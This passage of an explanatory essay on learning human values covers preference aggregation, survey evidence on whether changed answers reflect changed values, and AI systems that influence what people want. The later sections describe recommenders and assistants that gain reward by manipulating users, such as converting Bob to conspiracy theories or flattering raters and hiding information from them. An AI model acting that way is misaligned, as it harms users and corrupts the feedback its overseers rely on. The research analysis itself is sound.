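The result also depends on how developers process the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce each pair to a majority vote before training. This leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Among the original raters, a beats both b and c by 60 to 40, so a wins. After the newcomers join, a beats b by 90 to 40, b beats c by 100 to 30, and c beats a by 70 to 60, so all three tie. The same newcomers who put a ahead of b under the Borda count therefore remove a's lead under Copeland.

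Near-duplicate answers can cancel the newcomers' influence. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of b that all 130 people rank just below b. The four places now earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so b gets 270 points, a gets 240, and b wins again. This could easily happen by accident, because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer.

This favours the bargaining view on one point. The instruction to "count everyone" doesn't identify a target until somebody chooses a rule for combining preferences, and reasonable rules can lead to different conclusions about what should change when newcomers are included.

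### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data from everyone. A defender of the impartial objective could still reply that the target is everyone's average utility and that the Borda count is just a bad estimate of it, but switching to another method that uses only comparisons would not guarantee the right ranking.

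They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students about university and can mention Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 students have high incomes, and each of them loses 1 unit of utility by reading about the grants. If each of the other 20 gains 20 units, mentioning the grants produces a net gain of 400 − 80 = 320. If each gains only 2, there is a net loss of 40. In both cases 80 students prefer not to see the information and 20 prefer to see it, so the data are identical.

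Including low-income students is therefore not enough. The system also has to learn how much they have at stake, for example from what they would give up to get the information or from how many could afford to enrol. This is harder than collecting comparisons, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. People can also gain by misreporting simple rankings. In the vote among the original 100 raters, the 60 who favoured a could have falsely ranked b last, which would have cut b to 80 points and let a win with 120. Giving extra weight to intense preferences can also let extremists control a system, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn.

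They propose having the reward model learn a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something missing from the data, such as the rater's income, may affect the ratings. They tested this on comparisons in which half the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. One version of the method attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the text, compared with 89% when it used only the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harmlessness data. The method can therefore detect a disagreement that nobody recorded, but not if one of the groups involved supplied no ratings.

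### Learning each group's values separately

Developers can avoid some of these problems by not fitting a single set of priorities to everyone. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) learns several sets of priorities, expressed as weights, from one dataset. The algorithm assigns each person to the set that best predicts their choices, adjusts each set to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats. It also rewards sets that differ clearly from one another, so that it doesn't describe the same group twice.

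They tested it on 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the choices, and three sets matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers cared mainly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. The improvement is small, but the single set gave cost no weight, so a railway that relied on it would have ignored what mattered most to about a tenth of its passengers.

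Those 38 travellers may not value low cost in the same way that the others value comfort. Their average household income was about 9% below the overall average, while that of the travellers who cared about time was about 10% above it. Some may have chosen cheaper routes because they couldn't afford better ones. A system that treated low cost as a lasting value of theirs would keep offering them cheap routes after they got a pay rise.

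*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions and learns a separate policy for each group. Its experiments used only simulated people. The method usually found four groups in a firefighting task with five sets of priorities, and between four and six in a driving task with 14. Merging similar groups gives a simpler description, but a small group with unusual needs could disappear.

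Both methods assume that people roughly agree on what each value means. Excluded groups may have good reason to dispute this. Residents whom the police often stop without cause may mean something different by "safety" than residents who feel protected by the police.

Like Freedman's jury, a system that learns people's values separately still needs a voting rule when they have to share a decision. A rail company can show each traveller a different route, but the city has to set one budget for everyone.

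### Measuring wishes before people can vote

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by recording what excluded people want before they gain a say. In the city, they could ask both newer and established residents how much road spending they would give up for another unit of clinic spending. They could then calculate the impartial budget and publish it as a forecast before the first election under the new rules. With the utilities used earlier, the forecast would be 70 for roads and 30 for clinics.

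If the budget moved to about 70/30 and stayed there, that would support the view that the old record was a biased sample of a stable target. Suppose instead that it settled near 65/35, then moved further towards clinics when a new law raised their stopgap funding. If people's survey answers hadn't changed, bargaining would be the better explanation. Defenders of the impartial objective could still say that the city should have chosen 70/30, but they would have to accept that its budgets are poor evidence of what residents want, even after everyone can vote.

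People's answers might also change once they could vote. To test whether the vote caused the change, the city could extend it to different districts in different years, and researchers could survey the same people before and after. Answers from residents still waiting for the vote would show how opinion was changing without it. If people began asking for more soon after gaining the vote, their earlier answers may have been adaptive. The researchers would therefore also need measures that depend less on what people have learned to expect, such as untreated illness and the distance to the nearest clinic.

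## Is a changed answer a changed value?

If researchers survey a city's residents before and after a vote, some will give different answers the second time even if the vote had no effect on them. They may have misread a question, felt tired, or never had a firm view. A system that updates on such answers treats noise as a change in values, but one that dismisses every changed answer as noise will keep pursuing goals that people have thought about and given up.

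All five positions depend on telling these cases apart. Defenders of a stable objective attribute changed answers to mistakes or new information, and need evidence for those explanations. An updating system has to decide when a new answer should replace an old one. People who favour extrapolated preferences want to count only what someone has learned. A bargain or an agreed standard is worth little if the parties were wavering when they accepted it.

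### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, including the patient's number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes, and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants did up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the facts and patients in a different order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

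Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover only the 404 of these who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Just 132 people completed all five sessions, which took a little over eight days on average. If careless participants were more likely to drop out, the results understate how much people waver.

On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed them least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more often when the facts were evenly divided.

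Keswani and colleagues measure response stability as the share of times a participant gave her most common answer to a case. If she sees a case ten times and picks patient A eight times, she scores 0.8. Someone who flipped a coin each time would score about 0.62 on average, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance. By this comparison, most people were not answering at random, even on the least stable cases.

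The score doesn't depend on the order of the answers. A woman scores 0.8 if she picks B throughout the first session and A in the other four. A woman who always means to pick A but picks B twice by mistake gets the same score.

### Did people's priorities change?

A second measure, model stability, looks for changes in how people decide. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers from each session, estimating how much each fact mattered to her. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients:

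model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Scores were lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Participants' answers were less stable when they found a case difficult, used more of the facts, or took longer to respond. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for that conclusion, because noise would produce it too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with fixed priorities picks the patient with the higher reward 88% of the time when the gap in reward is 2, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. Her answers will therefore be least stable on close cases, even though her priorities stay the same.

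Noise also affects the second measure. A model fitted to 60 wavering answers will differ from one session to the next even if the person's priorities stay the same, and participants with less stable answers tended to have less stable models. The decline over time is harder to attribute to noise, since random error should affect nearby and distant sessions equally. It suggests that some people's priorities did shift, though probably not by much.

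The researchers divided participants into four groups by splitting each measure at its median:

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but started by using more facts |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many facts in much the same way |
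| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many facts, but changed how much each one mattered |

The pattern in the last row may be partly noise. The researchers measured it by adding up the changes between consecutive sessions, so the total can only rise, and random differences between the fitted models add to it.

Unstable answers were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. A single language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of 5 points, but it did worse for every group. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, a model that always predicts her usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. In three of four tests, however, errors in the least stable group also grew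 as participants answered more questions after the training session. Either a shift in priorities or growing boredom could cause this.

Most people's lives change little in two weeks, so the study gives a useful estimate of how much moral judgements waver over a short period. It can't show whether a new priority will last, or how people's values respond to events such as illness or parenthood. The participants were also laypeople whose choices had no consequences for real patients.

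### Asking again after two years

The General Social Survey interviewed several groups of Americans three times each, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses these interviews to compare two accounts of how adults' answers change. Under "active updating", people revise their views and keep the new ones until something else changes them. Under "settled dispositions", each person has a baseline formed before the survey began and returns to it after any temporary change.

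The third interview can separate the two. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If changes are temporary, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey estimate:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. A φ of 0.5 means the two earlier answers predict it equally well, which fits settled dispositions. Values closer to 1 are evidence of active updating.

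One survey question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 as the number of people whose change lasted.

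The true number is probably about twice that. If 37 people had changed their minds for good and half of the other 220 had repeated the new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. Those 37 would still be under 2% of the sample and only about one in seven of those who changed their answer. A system that permanently updated whenever someone changed their answer to this question would be wrong about six times out of seven.

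Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on about 40% of the 183 questions they studied, and usually only a little on the rest. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a second method that makes fuller use of all three answers. It analysed each group of interviewees separately, giving 536 sets of answers. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the sets and active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive.

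A lasting change of answer may not be a change of values either. The strongest evidence of updating came from a question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. φ was 0.95 for people interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, but only 0.57 for those interviewed from 2010 to 2014. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the earlier group's first two interviews. Many people may have judged both presidents by the same standards and reached different verdicts.

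### Small changes over longer periods

Four years may be too short to see people change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) studied 428 measures from six longer-running surveys in five countries and concluded that people keep changing as they move through life. A model in which each person's answers could gradually rise or fall best fitted 297 of the measures, while a model of settled dispositions best fitted 112. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, which is about one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points.

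These results conflict less than they seem to, as Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. The earlier studies mostly asked whether people change at all, and with enough data the answer is nearly always yes. Edelmann and colleagues instead divided the variation in answers to 609 questions into three parts:

- **Stable differences between people** usually accounted for 55–70% of the variation.
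- **Lasting change within people** usually accounted for 3–8%.
- **Short-term fluctuation and measurement error** usually accounted for 22–37%.

The study modeled each person's lasting change as a straight line over time, so a sudden conversion would count partly as fluctuation. Even so, if a system asks the same person again, a changed answer will probably reflect much more fluctuation than lasting change.

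If someone's disposition is settled, her answer from four years ago is as informative as her answer from two years ago, and the average of the two is a better estimate of it than either alone. This is a reason to be cautious about discounting old answers.

Asking more than once helps a system tell a changed value from a stray answer. Suppose a woman's answer to a yes-or-no question matches her current view 80% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that she has changed her mind since the system last asked. One contrary answer raises the chance that she has changed her mind to 17%, two in a row raise it to 46%, and three to 77%. The answers should come from different days, because one bad evening could explain all three.

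Developers need to ask some people more often than others. Kiley and Vaisey found that the amount of lasting change differed by age on 22 of the questions they studied, and on 14 of these it was greater among younger people. Edelmann and colleagues found that on more than 80% of the American survey's questions, lasting change explained a larger share of the differences among people without a university degree than among graduates. If a developer asks everyone equally often, its records will probably go out of date faster for young people and people without degrees.

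### When generations replace one another

Public opinion can change a lot even if individual adults change little, partly because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. In a 1972 survey, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, this view was so rare that the survey dropped the question.

Suppose support for a policy rises from 40% to 50% over some years, during which a fifth of the population dies and is replaced by young adults. Of those who died, 20% supported the policy, and 60% of their replacements do. This replacement raises overall support by 0.2 × (60 − 20) = 8 points. Support among the remaining four fifths rises from 45% to 47.5%, which adds the other 2 points. A developer who asked only the original raters again would see a rise of 2.5 points and miss most of the change.

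The share of change that comes from a changing population varies by subject. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change*, a report on American attitudes from 1972 to 1996, found that demographic changes, including but not limited to new generations, could explain about a third of the change in a typical attitude. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction published between 1880 and 1999. Slightly more than half of the change over time was better explained by when authors were born than by when they published.

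Opinion on two issues can also shift in different ways during the same period. Kiley and Vaisey found that many Americans changed their minds about gay marriage between 2006 and 2014, when prominent politicians were doing so too. Support for legalising marijuana grew as well, but mainly because younger generations replaced older ones.

A developer therefore needs to ask some of the same people again to see whether they have changed their minds, and also recruit new people to see how the population has changed. A completely new sample each year would give an accurate picture of current opinion, but it couldn't show whether anyone had reconsidered.

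This also suggests a change to Freedman's sliding window, which drops jurors after a fixed number of periods. If dispositions are mostly settled, a juror recruited ten years ago may still represent people of her generation accurately. It would be better to keep her and reduce her generation's share of the jury as its share of the population falls. She should answer again any questions on which people are changing their minds.

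### Telling reflection from fatigue

Even a real and lasting change may not be one that a system should follow. In the kidney study, nearly half the participants were in the two groups that came to rely more on a single fact. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been mentally tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what mattered to them by making many choices.

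Suppose two women begin by considering whether patients have children, how long they have waited and how many years of life they would gain, and end by always choosing the patient who would gain the most years. The first is tired of the task and wants a quick rule. The second has decided that it is unfair to disadvantage childless patients. If they make the same choices in all 300 comparisons, a system can't tell the women apart from their choices alone, just as in the doughnut example. But it should probably follow the first woman's early answers and the second woman's later ones.

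Other evidence could distinguish them:

| What researchers could do | If she was tired | If she had reconsidered |
|---|---|---|
| Give her a few comparisons after a rest | She takes children into account again | She still ignores them |
| Ask her why she changed | She says she wanted to finish, or can't explain | She says the old rule was unfair to childless patients |
| Show her an early and a later choice that conflict | She stands by the early one | She stands by the later one |

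People's stated reasons also need checking. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them. These self-reports matched participants' choices least well in the two groups with more stable answers, apparently because people in those groups said they cared about facts they rarely used. Researchers could test the second woman's explanation by showing her pairs of patients who differ only in their number of children. If her explanation is right, she should have no consistent preference.

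The time someone spends on a decision is a poor measure of reflection. Participants who took longer gave slightly less stable answers, perhaps because they found the choices harder.

A change caused by new information is easier to check, at least when researchers know what the person learned. Suppose she changed her priorities after reading that transplants rarely succeed in patients who used to drink, and the claim turns out to be false. Researchers could tell her so. If she returns to her earlier view, the change came from a factual mistake, and the system should discard the change.

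Requiring a change to result from information or reflection would exclude some changes that should count, such as the new concerns that can come with raising a child. A system that accepted only well-explained changes would also favour people who are good at explaining themselves.

Later endorsement avoids this problem because the person only has to say she stands by the change. But people also endorse preferences they have adapted to poor circumstances, and a system that changed what someone wanted might get her endorsement too. So how the change came about matters as well as whether she approves of it now. It would help to have a record of what she had read, what options she had and who was trying to influence her, though collecting it would invade her privacy.

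These checks take time, so a system can't run them on every changed answer. They are most useful when a decision is hard to reverse. If an assistant wrongly concludes that someone has stopped liking spicy food, that person can correct it at the next meal. A hospital that uses people's answers to decide which patients get kidneys first should find out why those answers changed before acting on them, because some patients could die before it corrects a mistake.

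## Can a system follow preferences without steering them?

A system that is learning someone's preferences may also change them. Suppose a city uses an AI assistant to draft its budget and answer residents' questions about roads and clinics, and scores the assistant by how satisfied residents are with the budget. The assistant can score well by drafting a budget that residents already want, or by persuading them to accept the one it drafted.

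Software can change people's views. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Because they gave up the whole platform, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the system that chose what people saw.

### A model in which the person can change

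An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It keeps the usual states s and actions a. Three other parts allow for changes in the person:

- **Cognitive states, θ:** the person's possible conditions, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she judges things.
- **Transitions, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a):** the probability that an action moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
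- **Reward functions, R_θ(s, a, s′):** one for each cognitive state.

In cooperative IRL, θ never changes, but here the system's actions can change it. Each reward function can also score any step, including steps where θ has a different value. For example, Alice had a view in January about what she should eat in June.

Sometimes one policy is best according to every view the person could come to hold, and the system should then follow it. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide which view to judge policies by before any of them can be called best.

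### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original view. The original Bob rates each showing at −100, even when he imagines having become a believer, but the converted Bob rates it at +100. Doing nothing scores 0.

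Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob would give each showing at the time. The first showing scores −100 because he hasn't changed yet, and the next two score +100 each. The total is +100, so the system does better by converting him. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

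One objection is that −100 must understate how much the original Bob minds. If he gave the first showing −1,000, the system would need 12 showings to increase the total score, but it would still convert him if it planned that far ahead. He could try to prevent this by lowering his score further for longer plans. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute.

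The system could instead judge everything by Bob's initial view. Three showings then score −300, so it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, three showings score +300. If he later came to doubt the theories, the system would try to convert him back, which is lock-in for one person. Retraining the system at intervals may not help, because if Bob still believes the theories, he will ask for more of the same.

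Most people would side with the original Bob, but nothing in the scores or transitions justifies this. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same mathematical structure, in which a tired woman, Diana, is scrolling through bad news and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has more energy, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the later Diana. No rule based only on the scores and transitions can favour the earlier view in Bob's case and the later one in Diana's.

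### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it changes how the person's views develop, compared with doing nothing. These changes can be side effects of pursuing something else.

| Objective | Whose view counts | Influence it can reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Making her easier to please | Later approval can outweigh her early objections |
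| Final reward | The person's at the end | Anything that wins her approval by then | Her earlier views count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeping her as she was, or changing her to meet an early goal | She can't effectively change her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held without the system | Changes those views favour | It can't help her improve on those views |
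| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, which must develop as they would have without the system | None | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once | The system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One view chosen as correct | Whatever that view favours | Somebody has to choose the view |
| ParetoUD | Every view she could come to hold | Changes that no view rates below inaction | It often permits only inaction |

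Raters who compare a language model's finished answers judge them after reading them, which is close to final reward. The model can then earn higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward.

Ignoring changes in a person's views does not remove the incentive to cause them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step of that life at −10. Under initial reward, the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he is, because that is what he originally wanted. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition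 without the assistant.

An assistant that maximizes final reward makes Derek a poet for every step but the last, then stops encouraging him. He becomes ambitious again and approves of his years as a poet, even though he hated them at the time.

In a thought experiment by Carroll and colleagues, a robot helps a person play a kitchen video game. The player likes delivering plates of soup, and whichever task she does becomes more enjoyable to her. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more chances to enjoy herself if she liked handling onions. Under real-time reward, the robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until she learns to like onions, whereas under initial reward it has a reason to keep her away from the onions in case she starts to like them.

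Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies if it is at least as good as inaction according to every view the person could come to hold. The system then picks a Pareto-optimal policy from those that qualify, treating each view as a separate principal. In the cases of Bob, Derek and Diana, the system does nothing.

Oddly, this caution means that an objection from any reachable view is enough to block an action, including views that only manipulation could produce. Suppose an assistant could talk a user into joining a sect that rejects medicine. As a sect member, she would object to reminders about her pills, so the assistant can't send them even though it has no plan to convert her. ParetoUD may therefore allow a system to do less as it gains more ways to influence people.

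The rule can also be too permissive. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores his life at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant could make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But the anxious Charlie scores his new life at −5. Each version compares the two amounts of water while holding its own level of worry constant, so none of them counts the worry that the assistant created.

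### How far ahead the system plans

Designers might hope to prevent manipulation by making the system plan only a short way ahead. This would protect the original Bob, because showing him conspiracy theories isn't worthwhile in a plan of one or two steps. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the plan contains.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about real-time reward for a simple case in which the person has two possible views, the change from one to the other is permanent, and the outcome of every action is certain. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. The size of the person's initial objection affects only how long the horizon must be.

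But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence causes. Suppose a clickbait headline earns a news site 3 points today but damages the reader's trust, so that each later visit earns 1 point. An honest headline earns 2 points on every visit. A system that looks one visit ahead chooses clickbait. Over three visits, starting with clickbait earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points, while starting with an honest headline earns at least 6. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a system that plans over months might learn that it can make people addicted.

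The best planning horizon isn't simply "short" or "long" either. In one constructed example, influencing preferences loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence is the better choice only for plans of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested only 5-step and 20-step plans would not see the system choose it.

### A learner that can move its own target

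A more capable system would have more ways to change people, which creates a special problem for value learning. People who worry about advanced AI often argue that a system will protect its current goal, because that goal would be harder to achieve if it were replaced. But a system told to satisfy human values, whatever they are, could keep that goal while changing people's values.

A system that both learns people's preferences and influences them would be like a tailor who wants to make whatever is in fashion and also edits the fashion magazines. He could study what people like, but if he had a large stock of grey suits, it would be easier to tell people that they like grey suits. His customers would be satisfied, and he would have steered their tastes while still trying to follow fashion.

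It is unclear what values people had before a widely used system influenced them, which makes it hard to avoid steering by following those values instead. Values from just before advanced AI arrived would offer little guidance on technologies nobody had yet encountered. Estimating what people would value in a world without AI means describing a society that doesn't exist. Averaging people's values over many years would slow the system's influence on them, but a system acting over a long enough period could still move the average.

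This argument depends on how designers write the goal. If the system has to satisfy the preferences people have today, and they object to manipulation, then manipulating them scores badly. But that goal locks in today's preferences, as initial reward does. The argument also assumes a system that plans over long periods and can reliably change people's values. It gives a good reason not to build such a system with an objective like real-time or final reward, but it is not evidence about how present systems behave.

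### Helping people without a complete theory

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between being very cautious, which may mean doing little, and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain "cautiously optimistic" because people help one another in generally acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes. For example, teachers influence their pupils, and therapists try to change how their patients think.

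This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a system must be perfect before it can help. It also fits ordinary cases, such as an assistant that encourages Diana once to exercise and accepts her refusal. But human help is acceptable partly because each person's influence is limited. A bad teacher influences a few hundred pupils, who have other teachers, and parents can complain. A single AI system may advise millions of people in private, and its developer may earn more if they spend longer using it. It may be more useful to compare an AI assistant with a therapist, whose influence is subject to professional rules, than with a friend.

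### Feedback between models and users

A system used by millions might also influence their views collectively. Language models learn from what people write and prefer, people consult the models, and later models learn from those people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could entrench shared beliefs, including false ones. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real users.

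In the mathematical model, everyone estimates the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and consults an AI, which combines everyone's estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking someone's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of past evidence by

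(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

For 100 people with trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product of group size and the two trust values is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If trust rises to 0.12 in both directions, the product is 1.44, and after ten round trips the group gives its early evidence about 38 times its proper weight. New measurements can't outweigh that evidence, so the group becomes certain of a conclusion based on its early errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost surely settles on a false answer when the product is above 1, and finds the truth when it is 1 or below. In their simulations, 15 at each of three values, the groups approached the truth at 0.9 and every group settled on a wrong answer at 1.1.

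Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, but how easily it is met depends on how trust changes with group size. If the AI gives each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, as it would in an ordinary average, the product is just λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than its stated confidence justifies, however many of them there are. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to reduce their trust as groups get larger. They also mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data, both of which could weaken the loop.

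In their second test, the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 simulated people and an "authority" that could see all their opinions. Each person started with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and consulted the authority in every round. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the debate about US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

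This shows that such a loop can produce agreement among language models instructed to consult an authority and update their views. But the same model played every role, and it may have moved the group towards its own biases. Researchers could check this by repeating the simulation with an authority that can't see the group's opinions. If the group still converged on the same views, feedback would not explain the agreement.

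### What the usage data show

The third test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

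If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. Diversity among these value-related concepts fell for GPT-4 users but rose for GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both changes were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a bend on the exact date of a switch is harder to attribute to them. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study, but for one of the GPT-3.5-turbo updates, only two of the six measures of diversity fell significantly. When they followed the most active 1% of users, they found lower diversity after updates on all six measures, but only two of those results were significant, and the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

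Several other explanations are possible:

- A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people use it for those tasks more often.
- Users may have moved specialised work between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo.
- GPT-4 data are missing for four months. The analysis of individual users adjusts for this, but may not remove the whole effect.

Even if an update caused a drop, this wouldn't show that the model had learned its users' views and passed them back. A change in its style or in what it refuses to discuss could have the same effect. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention rather than what they believe. Two people who ask about abortion may want opposite laws, and a thousand people could adopt the same opinion while discussing a wide range of subjects. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops, and call for randomised experiments.

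Other research supports parts of the loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite controlled studies in which AI help improved individuals' writing or ideas but made different people's work more alike. They say no one has studied the next step, in which the more uniform work becomes training data for later models. They also say there isn't yet enough evidence to tell how often people let an AI make important decisions for them rather than just ask it for information.

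They don't think uniformity is inevitable either. It depends on how similar the leading models are, how varied people's questions are, and how often people act on the models' advice. AI could also increase diversity by giving people access to expertise they couldn't otherwise afford.

If the full loop exists, it would be hard to undo. Developers can keep text written before language models became common, and filter out text that models wrote. But as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out, this doesn't help if people's judgements have changed. A value learner trained on new raters' stated preferences might partly be measuring the influence of earlier models.

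### Governing the path of preferences

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose to govern how that happens. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary urges through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. Their model resembles a DR-MDP, but it separates beliefs from preferences and adds the design of the interaction, such as which options appear first. The system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

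1. **Inner coherence:** it should not put a person's urges, goals and values into lasting conflict.
2. **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, she should not strongly regret what happened.
3. **Bounded influence:** her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy.
4. **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where they affect her preferences.
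5. **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Unlike the scores alone, the fourth constraint can distinguish Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while the trainer can nudge Diana without misleading her. Separating beliefs from preferences is therefore an improvement. The second constraint can't protect Bob on its own, because he has no regrets once he is converted.

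The third constraint can miss influence because it compares only the person's average preference under the system with the average under the baseline. Suppose a resident's support for clinics would be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the system. A news feed that is equally likely to push her to 0.1 or 0.9 also gives an average of 0.5, so the formula measures no influence. Comparing the full distributions instead of the averages would fix this.

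Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how fast people change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at each moment. With a cap of 0.05, the feed could move her from 0.45 to 0.55 in one step. To limit speed, the rule would have to measure the change between steps.

The proposal is a sketch, and Kanwal and Tran haven't tested it on users. They leave open how to measure preferences, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. They suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system, since comparing the system with no teaching would make every successful lesson look like excessive influence. They also accept that staying close to a baseline is wrong for someone whose existing path includes addiction or violence. In those cases, somebody has to decide that a larger change would be an improvement.

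### Who decides which changes are allowed

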